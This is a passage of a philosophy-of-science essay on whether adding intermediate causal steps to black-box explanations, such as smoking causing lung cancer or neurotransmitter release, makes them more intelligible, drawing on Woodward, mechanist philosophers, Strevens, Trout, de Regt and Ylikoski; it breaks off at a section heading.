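# Does filling in the steps of a black-box explanation make it easier to understand?

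## What a black-box explanation is

A black-box explanation identifies a cause and its effect but does not give the steps between them. Such explanations are common in medicine, especially in epidemiology, the study of who falls ill, where and why. The best-known example is that smoking causes lung cancer, which governments acted on well before anyone could trace the steps from smoke to tumour. Many scientists and philosophers regard black-box explanations as unfinished and think they become intelligible once the missing steps are filled in. Others doubt that the steps always help. The philosopher Marina DiMarco (2021), in *Wishful Intelligibility, Black Boxes, and Epidemiological Explanation*, argues that adding them can mislead people about how widely a causal relationship holds.

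### Smoking and lung cancer

Fewer than 3,000 people in the United States died of lung cancer in 1930, compared with 41,000 in 1962. In *Summaries and Conclusions*, a chapter of its report *Smoking and Health*, the Surgeon General's advisory committee (1964) concluded that better diagnosis and an ageing population explained only part of the rise. Much of the committee's evidence came from simple comparisons between groups of people. In 29 studies, researchers compared the smoking histories of lung cancer patients with those of people without the disease, and in all but one, a higher proportion of the patients were cigarette smokers. Seven other studies followed 1,123,000 men over time, and the cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. The risk rose with the number of cigarettes smoked per day and the years of smoking, and it was lower in people who had quit.

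The committee concluded that cigarette smoking was "causally related to lung cancer in men" and that the hazard justified "appropriate remedial action", but it did not specify the action, which politicians then chose. Congress required a health warning on every cigarette packet in 1965 and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1969, as the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* recounts. The share of Americans who believed that smoking caused cancer rose from 44 percent in 1958 to 78 percent in 1968.

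By 1964, scientists had some evidence of how smoking might cause cancer. Chemists had found seven cancer-causing compounds in tobacco and its smoke, and pathologists had found abnormal cells in the airways of dead smokers. But nobody could connect these findings into a chain of steps from smoking to cancer, and the animal evidence was mixed. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* (2018) notes that tar painted on the shaved skin of mice and rabbits caused cancer. Tar applied to animals' lungs and windpipes mostly did not. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) counts ten of these lung and windpipe studies, all with negative or uncertain results, and concludes that the lack of animal evidence did not prevent the committee from reaching its verdict. The paper also examines six verdicts on smoking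 and various cancers from the reports of 1964 and 1982. The committees had autopsy evidence of cell changes in every case where they declared smoking a cause, and in none where they declined to. So the smoking case is a less pure example of black-box reasoning than people often suppose, because the committee had some evidence about the steps in between and probably gave it weight.

Later researchers filled in the steps between smoking and cancer, which Huang and Tang (2023) outline in *Smoking-Related DNA Alkylation Events Are Mapped at Single-Nucleotide Resolution*. Smoke contains benzo[a]pyrene, which enzymes in the body convert into a far more reactive compound, BPDE. BPDE bonds to guanine, one of the four bases that make up the DNA code. The cell can cut out the damaged piece and repair the gap. If it doesn't, it often miscopies the DNA, putting an A:T pair where a C:G pair should be.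 Such errors in genes that control cell growth can lead to cancer. About half of lung tumours carry a mutation in one of these genes, TP53, according to *Base damage, local sequence context and TP53 mutation hotspots* (2015). *Quantification and Mapping of Alkylation in the Human Genome* (2023) reports that exposing cells to BPDE damaged their DNA at some of the exact positions where patients' lung tumours carry mutations, including the most frequently mutated position in CDKN2A, a tumour-suppressing gene.

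Biologists are still adding detail. Human DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, with short stretches of linking DNA between them, and lung tumours have an unusual excess of mutations in the links. Morledge-Hampton, Lindberg and colleagues (2026), in *Altered benzo[a]pyrene adduct formation in nucleosomes establishes distinct mutational patterns*, asked whether BPDE does more damage there or whether cells repair the damage there less well. In their main analysis, damage peaked every 191.0 base pairs along the DNA and mutations every 190.3, while repair peaked every 170.9. Repair was also more active in the links. The excess mutations therefore seem to come from greater damage there.

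An explanation can get every step right and still account for only part of an effect. The steps above leave out at least one other way smoking causes cancer, since the 2015 paper on TP53 also attributes mutations in that gene to oxidative damage.

### Cause, intervention and intermediate cause

The committee knew that smoking caused lung cancer, but not how. On the philosopher James Woodward's influential interventionist account, one thing causes another if, in at least some circumstances, changing the first would change the second. So the committee knew, on this view, that changing people's smoking could change whether they got lung cancer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes Woodward's account as one of four main ways in which philosophers who write about mechanisms understand causation.

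The change has to be what Woodward calls an intervention, which is a change to one variable that can affect the outcome only through that variable. If a lottery decided who would smoke and everyone obeyed it, the draw would be an intervention on smoking, because the draw itself does nothing to lungs. A programme that persuaded smokers to quit and also moved them out of a polluted city would not be an intervention on smoking, because cleaner air might lower their cancer rate whether they quit or not. No one could run such a lottery, so the committee had to rely partly on men who had chosen to stop smoking and who may have differed from other smokers in other ways. The committee said that a statistical association was not enough to establish a cause.

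Woodward's definition doesn't refer to steps. A person can know that smoking causes lung cancer in his sense without having heard of benzo[a]pyrene. This knowledge doesn't imply that there are no steps. Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, suggests reading a general causal claim in epidemiology as a claim that some unspecified mechanism links the cause to the effect. (Most philosophers of science now use "mechanism" to mean parts and activities organised so that together they produce the phenomenon to be explained.) People often have good evidence that something exists before they know what it is.

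An intermediate cause, or mediator, is a variable that the cause changes and that in turn changes the effect. If the chain above is right, the amount of BPDE damage in a smoker's lung cells is a mediator. Smoking more increases the damage, and reducing the damage while the person kept smoking, say with a drug that improved DNA repair, would lower the risk of cancer. Smoking also causes yellow fingers, which are associated with lung cancer, but they aren't a mediator because removing the stains wouldn't lower the risk.

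Filling in a black-box explanation means adding intermediate causes to it. "Smoking causes lung cancer" becomes "smoking causes mutations, which cause lung cancer", and then "smoking delivers benzo[a]pyrene, which the body turns into BPDE, which damages DNA by bonding to guanine". There is no obvious place to stop, because each new link is itself a black box, and one can still ask why BPDE bonds to guanine. Broadbent uses this to argue against people who refuse to accept a cause until someone has found its mechanism. They would also have to demand a mechanism for every link inside that mechanism, and then for every link inside those, so no one could ever know that anything caused anything.

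### Stability

A relationship can be causal in Woodward's sense even if it holds only in a narrow range of circumstances. Striking a match causes it to light, but not if the match is wet or there is no oxygen. Stability is the extent to which a causal relationship keeps holding as background conditions change, and the domain of invariance is the set of background conditions over which it holds. For smoking and lung cancer, these conditions include a person's sex, age, genes and diet, the air they breathe, and the kind of tobacco they use.

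The 1964 evidence shows that stability comes in degrees. In the seven studies that followed men over time, the lung cancer death rate of smokers ranged from 4.9 to 20.2 times that of non-smokers. The claim that cigarette smoking raises a man's risk of lung cancer was therefore highly stable across the populations studied, but the claim that it multiplies his risk by eleven was not. A more exact claim about a relationship is likely to hold under fewer conditions.

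Evidence usually covers only part of the domain of invariance. For example, the committee wrote "in men" because its evidence for women was limited. Smoking does cause lung cancer in women, but the seven studies included no analyses of women, and the other data pointed the same way but were thinner. One of the main points on which defenders and critics of filling in disagree is whether people can use knowledge of the intermediate causes to tell what happens beyond the cases the evidence covers.

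### Two meanings of "black box"

People also use "black box" for cases where someone has recorded all the steps and still does not understand them. In the smoking case of 1964, by contrast, no one knew the steps between the cigarette and the tumour. A complete record of every molecule in a smoker's lungs over forty years would contain each event in the tumour's history, mixed in with a vast number of events that made no difference. A doctor given this record would understand little more about why the patient fell ill.

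Trained neural networks, the computer models behind current AI systems, are black boxes in the sense of the forty-year record. Their developers can read every number inside them but can often say very little about why a network gives one output rather than another. When a full record like this exists, researchers need to work out which parts of it matter and how to describe those parts at a level people can follow. A black-box explanation, as defined above, is instead missing steps, so researchers need to discover new variables to fill them in.

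### The dispute among epidemiologists

By the 1990s epidemiologists were arguing openly about whether their field should be content with black-box explanations. The practice had a strong record. Richard Doll and Richard Peto had argued in a 1981 report for the US government that careful analysis of population data could identify many environmental causes of cancer, and smoking was the obvious precedent. As Broadbent points out, waiting for a mechanism in a case like smoking can do serious harm to public health. But epidemiologists were also finding more and more "risk factors" without a matching growth in understanding or treatments, and some of the findings did not hold up. Health authorities acted on studies that seemed to show that hormone replacement therapy reduced the risk of heart disease, before later studies found the opposite.

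Mervyn Susser, one of the leading critics of black box epidemiology, objected with Ezra Susser that it related exposures directly to diseases and that its practitioners felt no obligation to study what came between. They wanted to replace the black box with "Chinese boxes", nested one inside another, in which researchers would study causes at every level from molecules to whole societies. They were concerned about more than missing biology, because a study that links individual habits to individual illness also leaves out the social conditions around both. The newsletter Epi Monitor announced a public debate in which Susser and Lisa Berkman would argue for a new paradigm and Kenneth Rothman and David Savitz would argue against it.

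Savitz (1994), in *In Defense of Black Box Epidemiology*, asks the reader to imagine a study with almost nothing wrong with it. The investigators chose their subjects without bias, measured everything accurately and controlled for other likely causes, and they found that disease rose steadily with exposure. He then keeps the study fixed and varies the biological background, starting with a version in which earlier work on animals and cells agrees with the result. Anyone who thinks that biology must come first has to say how much credibility the same study should lose when only the laboratory work around it is different. When other epidemiologists called for a unifying theory of the field, Savitz (1997) stated his own preference in the title of his paper, *The Alternative to Epidemiologic Theory: Whatever Works*.

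The two sides were partly answering different questions. Savitz's imaginary study is about when to believe a causal claim, and Susser was mostly concerned with what epidemiologists should investigate. Both could be right, and Broadbent comes close to saying so when he calls the discovery of mechanisms "a good goal, but a lousy method". He thinks a causal claim can be well supported before anyone knows the mechanism. But he also thinks nobody can explain why the relationship holds without knowing the mechanism, and that finding it increases understanding.

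An explanation can become more understandable in at least three ways. It can give people a stronger sense that they grasp why something happens, whether or not they do. It can show how the cause produces the effect, which is what mechanist philosophers such as Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver want from an explanation. Or it can become easier to use, so that particular people do better at a particular task, a quality DiMarco calls pragmatic intelligibility.

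## The mechanist view that intermediate steps show how an effect is produced

Machamer, Darden and Craver give the best-known statement of the mechanist view in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000). They base their account on examples from molecular biology and neurobiology and leave open how far it applies to other sciences, so anyone who uses it to criticise black-box explanations in epidemiology is extending it.

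### How a neuron passes on a signal

Neurons signal to one another with chemicals called neurotransmitters. When neurotransmitter reaches one end of a neuron, the neuron releases its own from the other end. Someone who knows only this has a black-box explanation of the release.

In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) summarises the steps that textbooks fill in. Neurotransmitter molecules bind to channels in the cell's outer membrane, and the channels open. Positively charged sodium ions rush in. The inside of a resting neuron is electrically negative compared with the outside, and the sodium makes it less negative, which biologists call depolarisation. The change in voltage opens neighbouring channels, more sodium enters, and the process repeats along the cell. At the far end, the voltage opens calcium channels. Calcium enters, and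 small sacs of neurotransmitter merge with the membrane and empty their contents outside the cell.

For Machamer and his co-authors, a mechanism consists of entities, such as channels and ions, and their activities, such as binding, opening and rushing in. In a mechanism written as A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities, and the explanation has a gap wherever someone can't name the activity. Replacing one regularity with several isn't enough. "Smoking causes mutations, which cause lung cancer" adds an intermediate cause, but a mechanist will still want to know the activity by which smoke alters DNA, such as BPDE bonding to guanine.

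Activities can be broken down further, and each field has a level at which its members usually stop. Machamer and colleagues say that explanations "bottom out" there. In molecular biology and neurobiology they find four kinds of activity at the bottom:

- mechanical ones, such as fitting, turning and pushing
- electrochemical ones, such as attracting, repelling and bonding
- energetic ones, such as the diffusion of a substance across a membrane
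- electromagnetic ones, such as the conduction of impulses along a nerve

On their account, a phenomenon becomes intelligible when someone describes how entities and activities of these accepted kinds produce it. In the sodium channel, for example, a corkscrew-shaped stretch of protein carries positive charges. As the voltage inside the cell rises, it repels these charges, the corkscrew turns, and a pore opens. Most neurobiologists accept repelling and turning without explaining them through quantum physics.

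### Sketches and schemata

Biologists rarely write out a whole mechanism. They often use what Machamer and his co-authors call a mechanism schema, an abstract description that they can fill in with known parts and activities. For example, a biologist can put a particular stretch of DNA into the schema "DNA → RNA → protein" and predict the order of the amino acids in the resulting protein.

A mechanism sketch, like a schema, leaves out details, but it does so because nobody knows what they are. Researchers can use these gaps, or black boxes, to decide where to look next. A sketch and a schema can look alike on paper, since an arrow may stand for a process that biologists understand well or one they know nothing about. Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) warns that filler terms conceal missing details in some models. If someone writes that depolarisation "triggers" the release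 of neurotransmitter, a reader can't tell from the word whether the writer knows about calcium's role.

A schema doesn't apply more widely just because it leaves out detail. For some viruses the schema is "RNA → protein", which is as abstract as the usual "DNA → RNA → protein" but holds for far fewer organisms.

### Gamow's holes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a cell has to join them in the right order. In the early 1950s nobody knew how cells did this. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram showing where the energy for joining amino acids came from and where in the cell this happened, but it had no step that put them in order. Zamecnik recalled in a 1999 letter that his group had known since 1944 that DNA must have some role.

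The physicist George Gamow's answer, proposed in 1954, was that amino acids fit into holes in the DNA double helix. James Watson knew of evidence that proteins form in association with RNA rather than directly on DNA, so he proposed that the holes were in RNA instead. The bases around each hole would determine its shape, so different amino acids would fit into different holes. Neighbouring amino acids would then bond to form the protein. The order of the bases would therefore fix the order of the amino acids.

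This was a good idea, but it was wrong. It fitted the evidence that RNA was involved and relied on activities that any biologist would accept. But by 1958 researchers had found that DNA varied greatly between species, while the RNA in ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA is, varied very little. Ribosomes this similar were unlikely to have enough differently shaped holes to make such different proteins.

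Cells actually order amino acids with two other kinds of RNA. Messenger RNA carries a copy of the DNA sequence to the ribosome. Transfer RNAs bring the amino acids, and their bases pair with matching bases on the messenger through hydrogen bonds, which are weak electrical attractions. So biologists had to find a new activity, hydrogen bonding, as well as new parts, the two kinds of RNA.

Zamecnik's diagram had an obvious gap, but it correctly identified the energy source and the site. Watson's had no gap at that point, but its central step was false. A researcher comparing how well the two showed amino acids being put in order would have preferred Watson's.

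Machamer and colleagues accept that an explanation doesn't have to be correct to make something intelligible. They say that Gamow's holes made protein synthesis intelligible by showing how it might work, and they say the same of the idea that nerves conduct signals by internal vibrations. If they are right, the fact that a mechanism makes sense is very weak evidence that it is the real one. A comparison of RNA across species counted against Gamow's holes, but the holes made just as much sense afterwards.

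What counts as intelligible also changes over time. In the seventeenth century, natural philosophers explained things by the shapes and motions of bodies, as in simple machines. Chemists and students of electricity later added new kinds of activity, and hydrogen bonding became an ordinary part of biology only in the twentieth century. Machamer and his co-authors conclude that intelligibility is probably "historically constituted and disciplinarily relative". They also suspect intelligibility is rooted in the human senses, since people can see collisions and feel themselves push and pull. They say they can't argue for this in the paper.

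### Is "intelligible" too vague?

A critic could object that this leaves the word "intelligible" with little content. The 2000 paper offers "no logical story" about why some activities have a privileged place in explanations. If "intelligible" only means "described in terms that a field currently accepts", then calling an explanation intelligible mostly describes the habits of people in that field. It doesn't follow that the explanation helps them predict or do anything better, and the philosopher J. D. Trout has questioned whether even a strong feeling of understanding is a sign of real understanding.

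Mechanists can reply that they have more than one standard. A how-possibly explanation only has to describe parts and activities that could produce the effect, while a how-actually explanation has to describe the ones that do. Watson's holes met only the how-possibly standard. How-possibly explanations are still useful because they give researchers something definite to test.

This reply deals well with mistaken mechanisms, but it doesn't clarify what "intelligible" means. A biologist can check whether transfer RNA delivers amino acids without knowing what makes a process intelligible. The how-actually standard seems to require mainly that an account be true, and it is hard to see what intelligibility adds beyond the use of terms that colleagues know.

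### How much detail mechanists want

In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) hold that an explanation of how something works must include some detail about the underlying mechanism but needn't include all of it. Only relevant details improve the explanation, and what is relevant depends on the contrast someone wants to explain, such as why a neuron released neurotransmitter when it could have released none. They are restating the position that Craver and David Kaplan took in 2020. Craver and Kaplan were rejecting critics' accusation that mechanists believe every added detail improves an explanation, which would make a list of every atom in a neuron the best explanation of its behaviour.

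They also accept that some explanations need no mechanism. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer and it pops. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and it can explain the pop when combined with the fact that Anna heated the balloon. But the law only describes how gases expand when heated, and explaining why they do requires the motion of their molecules. Similarly, exposure to neurotransmitter can explain why a neuron released its own at a particular moment, but not why neurons generally respond this way.

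This concedes a lot to defenders of black-box explanations. By the same reasoning, "he smoked for forty years" can help explain why a man got lung cancer, even though it leaves out the intermediate steps. The mechanist's complaint applies only when someone asks why smoking causes lung cancer.

Mechanistic explanations also need a test for which parts are relevant. *The requirements of mechanistic explanation* illustrates Craver's approach with a car. The engine, the accelerator and the fuel tank belong in an explanation of how the car accelerates, but the mud flaps don't. This only determines which parts to include at one level, not whether to describe the engine as an engine, as a set of pistons and valves, or as a very large number of iron atoms.

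It can also be hard to know when the list of relevant parts is complete. In *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations* (2015), Baetu objects that mechanists ask for all the relevant features but don't say how anyone could show that they have them. Baetu proposes using mathematical simulations to check whether the known parts are sufficient. If a simulated neuron with only the known channels behaved quite unlike a real one, something would probably be missing.

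### Four explanations of one neuron

Franklin-Hall thinks mechanists have no adequate rule for choosing between levels. She compares four explanations of why a neuron releases neurotransmitter when exposed to it. One is the textbook explanation above, and she designed the other three to be bad.

In one of the bad explanations, arriving neurotransmitter makes the membrane vibrate slightly, and then calcium enters at the far end. Franklin-Hall asks the reader to assume that the vibration always occurs but has no effect on what comes later. Another divides the neuron into four large chunks. The neurotransmitter changes the state of one chunk, which changes the state of the next, and so on until the last chunk releases neurotransmitter. The third describes the whole process atom by atom.

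All of these describe organised parts that change in regular ways and connect the input to the output. Mechanists can say that a good explanation should cite real causes, divide the system into its natural parts and choose the right level. Franklin-Hall calls these standards promissory notes, because mechanists haven't said how to apply them. Without these standards, she argues, the mechanist account is little more than the slogan "some explanations show how things work".

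The vibration is the easiest of the three for mechanists to exclude. Craver now relies on Woodward's account of causation, and on that account the vibration is not a cause of the release, because stopping it would leave the release unchanged. The chunks are harder to exclude. Blocking the signal in the second chunk would prevent the neuron from releasing neurotransmitter, so the state of that chunk is an intermediate cause. Yet a person who learned about all four chunks would know little more than that the signal travels along the cell. Adding true intermediate causes can therefore leave people with almost no idea of how a thing works.

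The atom-by-atom explanation raises the question of where to stop. Siegel and Craver leave open whether there is a general way to find the right level for such explanations. Researchers who look for mechanisms in artificial neural networks have to make a similar choice.

### Keeping only what makes a difference

In his 2008 book *Depth*, Michael Strevens proposed a rule for finding what made a difference to an event. One starts with a full description of the event's causes, from which it follows that the event occurs. One then removes everything that can go without breaking this inference, and makes the rest as abstract as possible, again without breaking it. Whatever is left made a difference to the event.

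The rule removes the vibration from the atom-by-atom description of the neuron. It also removes the exact path of each sodium ion, because the release still follows if we say only that enough sodium entered to open the next channels. The remaining description is much closer to the textbook explanation.

But the rule needs a limit, because "Enough sodium entered, or someone applied an electric current" is even more abstract, and the release would still follow. Strevens therefore adds that an abstract description must be cohesive, which means roughly that the different ways of satisfying it must be causally similar. This excludes the example, because sodium entry and an applied current are not similar enough.

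Philosophers have had a version of this dispute about Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the neuron. The model describes mathematically how a neuron's voltage changes as it carries a signal, but Hodgkin and Huxley built it without knowing the molecular structure of the channels that carry current through the cell's membrane. Craver regards the model as a sketch that later discoveries turned into an explanation. Levy's *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?* (2014) argues that Hodgkin and Huxley left out the molecules deliberately, and that their model explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the product of many tiny events. Levy's view fits Strevens's rule well, since the same total current would have the same effect on the voltage whichever channels carried it.

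According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver accepts that scientists often omit details for good practical reasons, because an ideally complete explanation would be unwieldy. This is a weaker claim than Levy's. Someone who omits details to save space would restore them if length didn't matter, but on Levy's view restoring them might not improve the explanation at all.

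### Woodward's proportionality

Woodward answers that a good explanation describes a cause in just enough detail to show which changes to it would change the effect. He calls this proportionality. Philosophers usually illustrate it with a pigeon trained to peck at red things. If the pigeon pecks at a scarlet card, we explain this better by saying that the card was red than by saying that it was scarlet, since the pigeon would have pecked at any red card.

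Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, gives formal conditions for explaining why a variable Y has the value y. The explanation needs a true statement that another variable X has the value x, and a function Y = f(X) that correctly gives the values Y would take under interventions on X. At least one of those interventions must change Y.

For the neuron, let R be 1 if the far end releases neurotransmitter and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose, to keep things simple, that it does so whenever its voltage passes a certain threshold, and let V be 1 if the voltage passes the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The explanation is then

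V = 1, and R = V.

Suppose the voltage reached +50 millivolts. V avoids the problems of three other explanations of why the neuron released neurotransmitter. Saying that it did so because the voltage reached exactly +50 falsely suggests that +49 would not have been enough. Listing every possible voltage with its result is accurate, but most of the distinctions in the list make no difference to R. Comparing +50 only with the resting voltage of –70 is also accurate, but it leaves out everything in between.

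Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, replies that the reason for preferring V would also favor bad explanations. If it is better to cover more of the conditions under which the effect occurs, the best explanation should cover all of them. A neuron also releases neurotransmitter when an experimenter injects calcium into it or when black widow spider venom reaches it. Let F be 1 if the voltage passes the threshold, someone injects calcium, or venom reaches the cell, and 0 otherwise. Then "F = 1, and R = F" covers more conditions than V does, but it is a terrible explanation.

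Blanchard defends Woodward by comparing what a person can work out from each explanation. Anyone who knows that R = V, and that V was 1, knows that keeping the voltage below the threshold and changing nothing else would have prevented the release. A person who knows only that R = F can't work this out, because for all they know the venom was responsible. Moving from V to F therefore loses information, whereas moving from "+50 as opposed to –70" to V doesn't, because any change that takes the voltage to –70 also takes it below the threshold. So Woodward can prefer V to the narrower description without having to prefer F to V.

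I think this answers the objection for single events like this one, and Blanchard claims no more than that.

 

Proportionality concerns how finely to describe a cause, and it doesn't require adding steps between cause and effect. "The neuron released neurotransmitter because neurotransmitter reached it" can be perfectly proportional without describing what happens inside the neuron. Siegel and Craver regard it as an open question whether mechanists can also use such standards to decide how deep to go inside a system.

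In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) reformulates proportionality in response to his critics and adds the idea of conditional irrelevance, which helps more with this question. As *Autonomy generalised* explains it, lower-level details can matter on their own, but some of them stop mattering once the higher-level facts are given.

In the neuron, the calcium step passes this test. A drug that blocks the calcium channels can prevent the release even if the voltage crosses the threshold, so someone who knows about the calcium can predict something they could not predict from the voltage alone. The exact path of each sodium ion fails the test because, once the voltage at the far end has crossed the threshold, rearranging the ions without changing the voltage makes no difference to the release. Adding those paths to the explanation therefore doesn't help a person who wants to know why the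 neuron released neurotransmitter.

Where to stop adding steps depends on the question. A doctor who wants to know why pufferfish toxin has stopped a patient's neurons from signalling needs to know that the toxin blocks sodium channels.

### Boxes inside boxes

Filling in the steps inside a black box always leaves smaller steps unexplained. For example, sodium channels open between the arrival of neurotransmitter and its release. A channel opens when a charged, corkscrew-shaped part of it turns, and the turning depends on the repulsion between charges, which most neurobiologists leave unexplained. Broadbent's regress is therefore also a problem for anyone who says that a black box makes an explanation unintelligible, since no explanation would then be intelligible.

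Machamer and his co-authors avoid the problem by letting each field decide where to stop. But then it is unclear why epidemiologists shouldn't stop at exposures and diseases, if their field accepts those terms. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, mechanists reply that "cause" is an abstract word that gets its content from more specific ones such as "scrape", "push" and "burn". "Smoking causes lung cancer" names no specific activity, unlike "the charges repel each other".

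The answer is only partly convincing. A biologist who says that charges repel each other usually can't say how they do it, just as the committee of 1964 couldn't say how smoking caused cancer. Repulsion may seem clearer mainly because it is more familiar. A better reason to explain how the sodium channel works, but not how charges repel, is that toxins and mutations can change the channel's workings, while nothing a doctor encounters will change whether like charges repel.

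## The feeling of understanding and the ability to use an explanation

An explanation that refers to familiar activities such as pushing and repelling can feel complete even when nobody can say how those activities work. Philosophers call this feeling the sense of understanding. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that it is a bad reason to accept an explanation. The philosopher Henk de Regt treats understanding as a skill, the ability to use an explanation. On that view, filling in the steps of a black-box explanation makes it more intelligible only if the steps help someone use it.

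### Trout's case against the feeling

Philosophers have proposed many formal tests of a good explanation, but Trout says that scientists and laypeople accept an explanation when it "feels right", and then often stop looking for a better one. Trout thinks this feeling is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true, because much of it comes from two biases that affect true and false explanations alike.

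Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that one could have predicted it. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the visits, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People tended to remember their estimates as more accurate than they had been, and after three to six months 84 percent showed the bias.

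Anyone who explains an event already knows how it ended, so hindsight can make the explanation more convincing than it should be. Trout takes an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. After a plane crash, investigators may trace the accident to a tired crew, bad weather and a misunderstanding over the radio. The story is persuasive and may be true, but crews are often tired and the weather is often bad, so a person who knew all these causes could predict very little about the next flight.

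The other bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people about the most common causes of death in the United States and had them state the odds that their answers were correct. When people put the odds at 100 to 1, they were right 73 percent of the time. Even at odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right only 85 to 90 percent of the time. Expertise does not seem to prevent overconfidence, since researchers have found it in physicists, economists and demographers reasoning about their own subjects.

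Trout also gives examples from history. Galen must have found it very satisfying to explain melancholy by an excess of black bile, and alchemists found their theories satisfying too. Ptolemy wrongly thought he had established that the Earth was at the centre of the universe and that all heavy things move towards it, so he concluded that it was "idle to seek for causes" of this motion.

Trout also argues that people can understand something without feeling that they understand it. In one kind of experiment, people spend several days listening to words in different voices. Later they recognise words faster and more accurately when they hear them in those voices, because they have learned what the voices sound like without noticing. Trout counts this as a form of understanding, though it is not the same as understanding why something happens. His comparison with eyesight is more helpful. People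 know what they see without knowing how their eyes work, and he sees no reason why a good explanation must feel transparent either.

Trout concedes that the feeling sometimes comes with true theories. Darwin called his explanation of the origin of species "so satisfactory". The physicist Jean Perrin marvelled that very different methods of measurement agreed about molecules, and he considered it almost certain that molecules exist. But that agreement was good evidence, and it justified his confidence. Trout writes that in explanation "there is no substitute for simply being (approximately) right". He concludes that if the feeling is reliable only when people have a good theory, its reliability comes entirely from the theory.

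Galen and Ptolemy are enough to show that an explanation can feel right and be wrong. Trout also claims that the feeling isn't positively correlated with accuracy, but a list of confident mistakes can't establish that. Testing that would require counting how often the feeling accompanies true explanations and how often it accompanies false ones. The figures on causes of death are some evidence against Trout's claim, because people who gave longer odds were right more often, even though they were far too confident.

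Lacking the feeling can also do harm. Trout says it sometimes makes people reluctant to accept true claims they don't personally understand. Someone in 1964 who refused to believe that smoking caused lung cancer until the steps made sense to them would have made this mistake.

### Genuine and counterfeit understanding

De Regt replied two years later in his *Discussion note* (2004). He read Trout as dismissing understanding as "irrelevant, if not dangerous" for anyone seeking knowledge, and as requiring only that an explanation be accurate. He defended a pragmatic kind of understanding that does help scientists gain knowledge.

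Trout and de Regt disagree, for example, about what it takes to understand why planes fly. Trout had written that in one sense a person understands this if she knows Bernoulli's principle (faster-moving air exerts less pressure) and facts such as the plane's weight and wing area. Newman (2012), in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, reports de Regt's reply that a person can know all this and still be unable to connect the principle to the facts. De Regt holds that she also needs the skill to construct an argument from the principle to the conclusion that the plane flies.

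Trout replied in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* (2005) that de Regt had fundamentally misinterpreted him. He said his target had been counterfeit understanding, the feeling people have when they accept a false explanation, and that de Regt had ignored his distinction between this and genuine understanding.

Trout has a point. In his 2002 paper, he says that if explanations give people understanding, it must consist of something other than a feeling, which does not amount to rejecting understanding. But he says very little there about what genuine understanding is, so it is easy to see how de Regt misread him.

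According to Newman, Trout gave three conditions for genuine understanding in 2005. The person's belief must be at least approximately true, she must have enough relevant background knowledge, and a reliable process must have produced the belief. Newman objects that a physics student could meet these conditions by memorising facts. She might learn Snell's law, which describes how light bends when it passes from one material to another, some facts about water droplets, and the fact that these produce a rainbow. She would then know the explanation without seeing why the rainbow follows from it. Newman compares her to someone who has memorised one grandmaster's game and thinks he understands how to win at chess.

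Newman's example of the student raises a problem for more than Trout's conditions. A medical student could memorise the chain from benzo[a]pyrene to BPDE to damaged guanine in the same way. She would have a filled-in explanation of lung cancer with only true steps, but she might be no better at answering any question other than what the steps are.

### Scientists' illusion of depth

In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) distrusts the feeling of understanding, as Trout does. But none of the studies Trout cites were about explanations, and other psychologists have since criticised the methods behind research on general overconfidence. Ylikoski relies instead on experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, in which people rated their understanding of everyday devices lower after trying to explain how they worked. Keil calls this the illusion of depth of understanding,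 and Ylikoski argues that scientists have it too.

He gives several reasons to expect this. Journals have detailed rules for presenting data and methods but none for explanations, which authors often leave vague in the discussion section. People in Keil's experiments could compare their answers with an expert's, but a scientist working on an unsolved problem has no such answer to check against. Scientists also depend on colleagues in other fields, whose understanding they can't easily test and who have reasons to exaggerate it.

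Ylikoski then suggests that familiarity might be one source of the illusion. People look for explanations when something surprises them. They rarely ask about things that behave as expected, so they can easily assume they already understand those things.

Another source of error matters even more for black boxes. Ylikoski thinks scientists often assume that every new fact about an event's causes adds to their understanding of it, even if the fact doesn't answer the question they are asking. For example, researchers who had worked hard to record the path of every sodium ion in a neuron would naturally want to believe they now better understood why it released neurotransmitter. Ylikoski says people make the same error about the parts of a system.

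These are hypotheses, and Ylikoski admits that he found little research on scientists to support them. He proposes making explanations more explicit. Scientists can state exactly which contrast they want to explain, such as why smokers get lung cancer more often than non-smokers. They can also write the explanation out as an argument to expose hidden assumptions. Writing out the argument works less well against filler terms like "triggers", which fit into a formal argument as easily as into an ordinary sentence.

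Ylikoski thinks people shouldn't ignore the feeling of understanding. Citing the philosopher Stephen Grimm, he calls it a fallible indicator of understanding. The feeling gives people the confidence to try something, and its absence is a sign that they should leave a task alone. A driver who looks under the bonnet and feels lost, for example, is right to call a mechanic. The feeling also signals when to stop searching, and people need some signal because complete knowledge of almost anything would take too long to acquire.

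This is a reasonable defence of the feeling in general, but it is weaker for explanations. Keil's participants judged their knowledge of facts and procedures quite well. They mainly misjudged their knowledge of how things work, which is what people want when they ask for the steps inside a black box.

### De Regt's alternative

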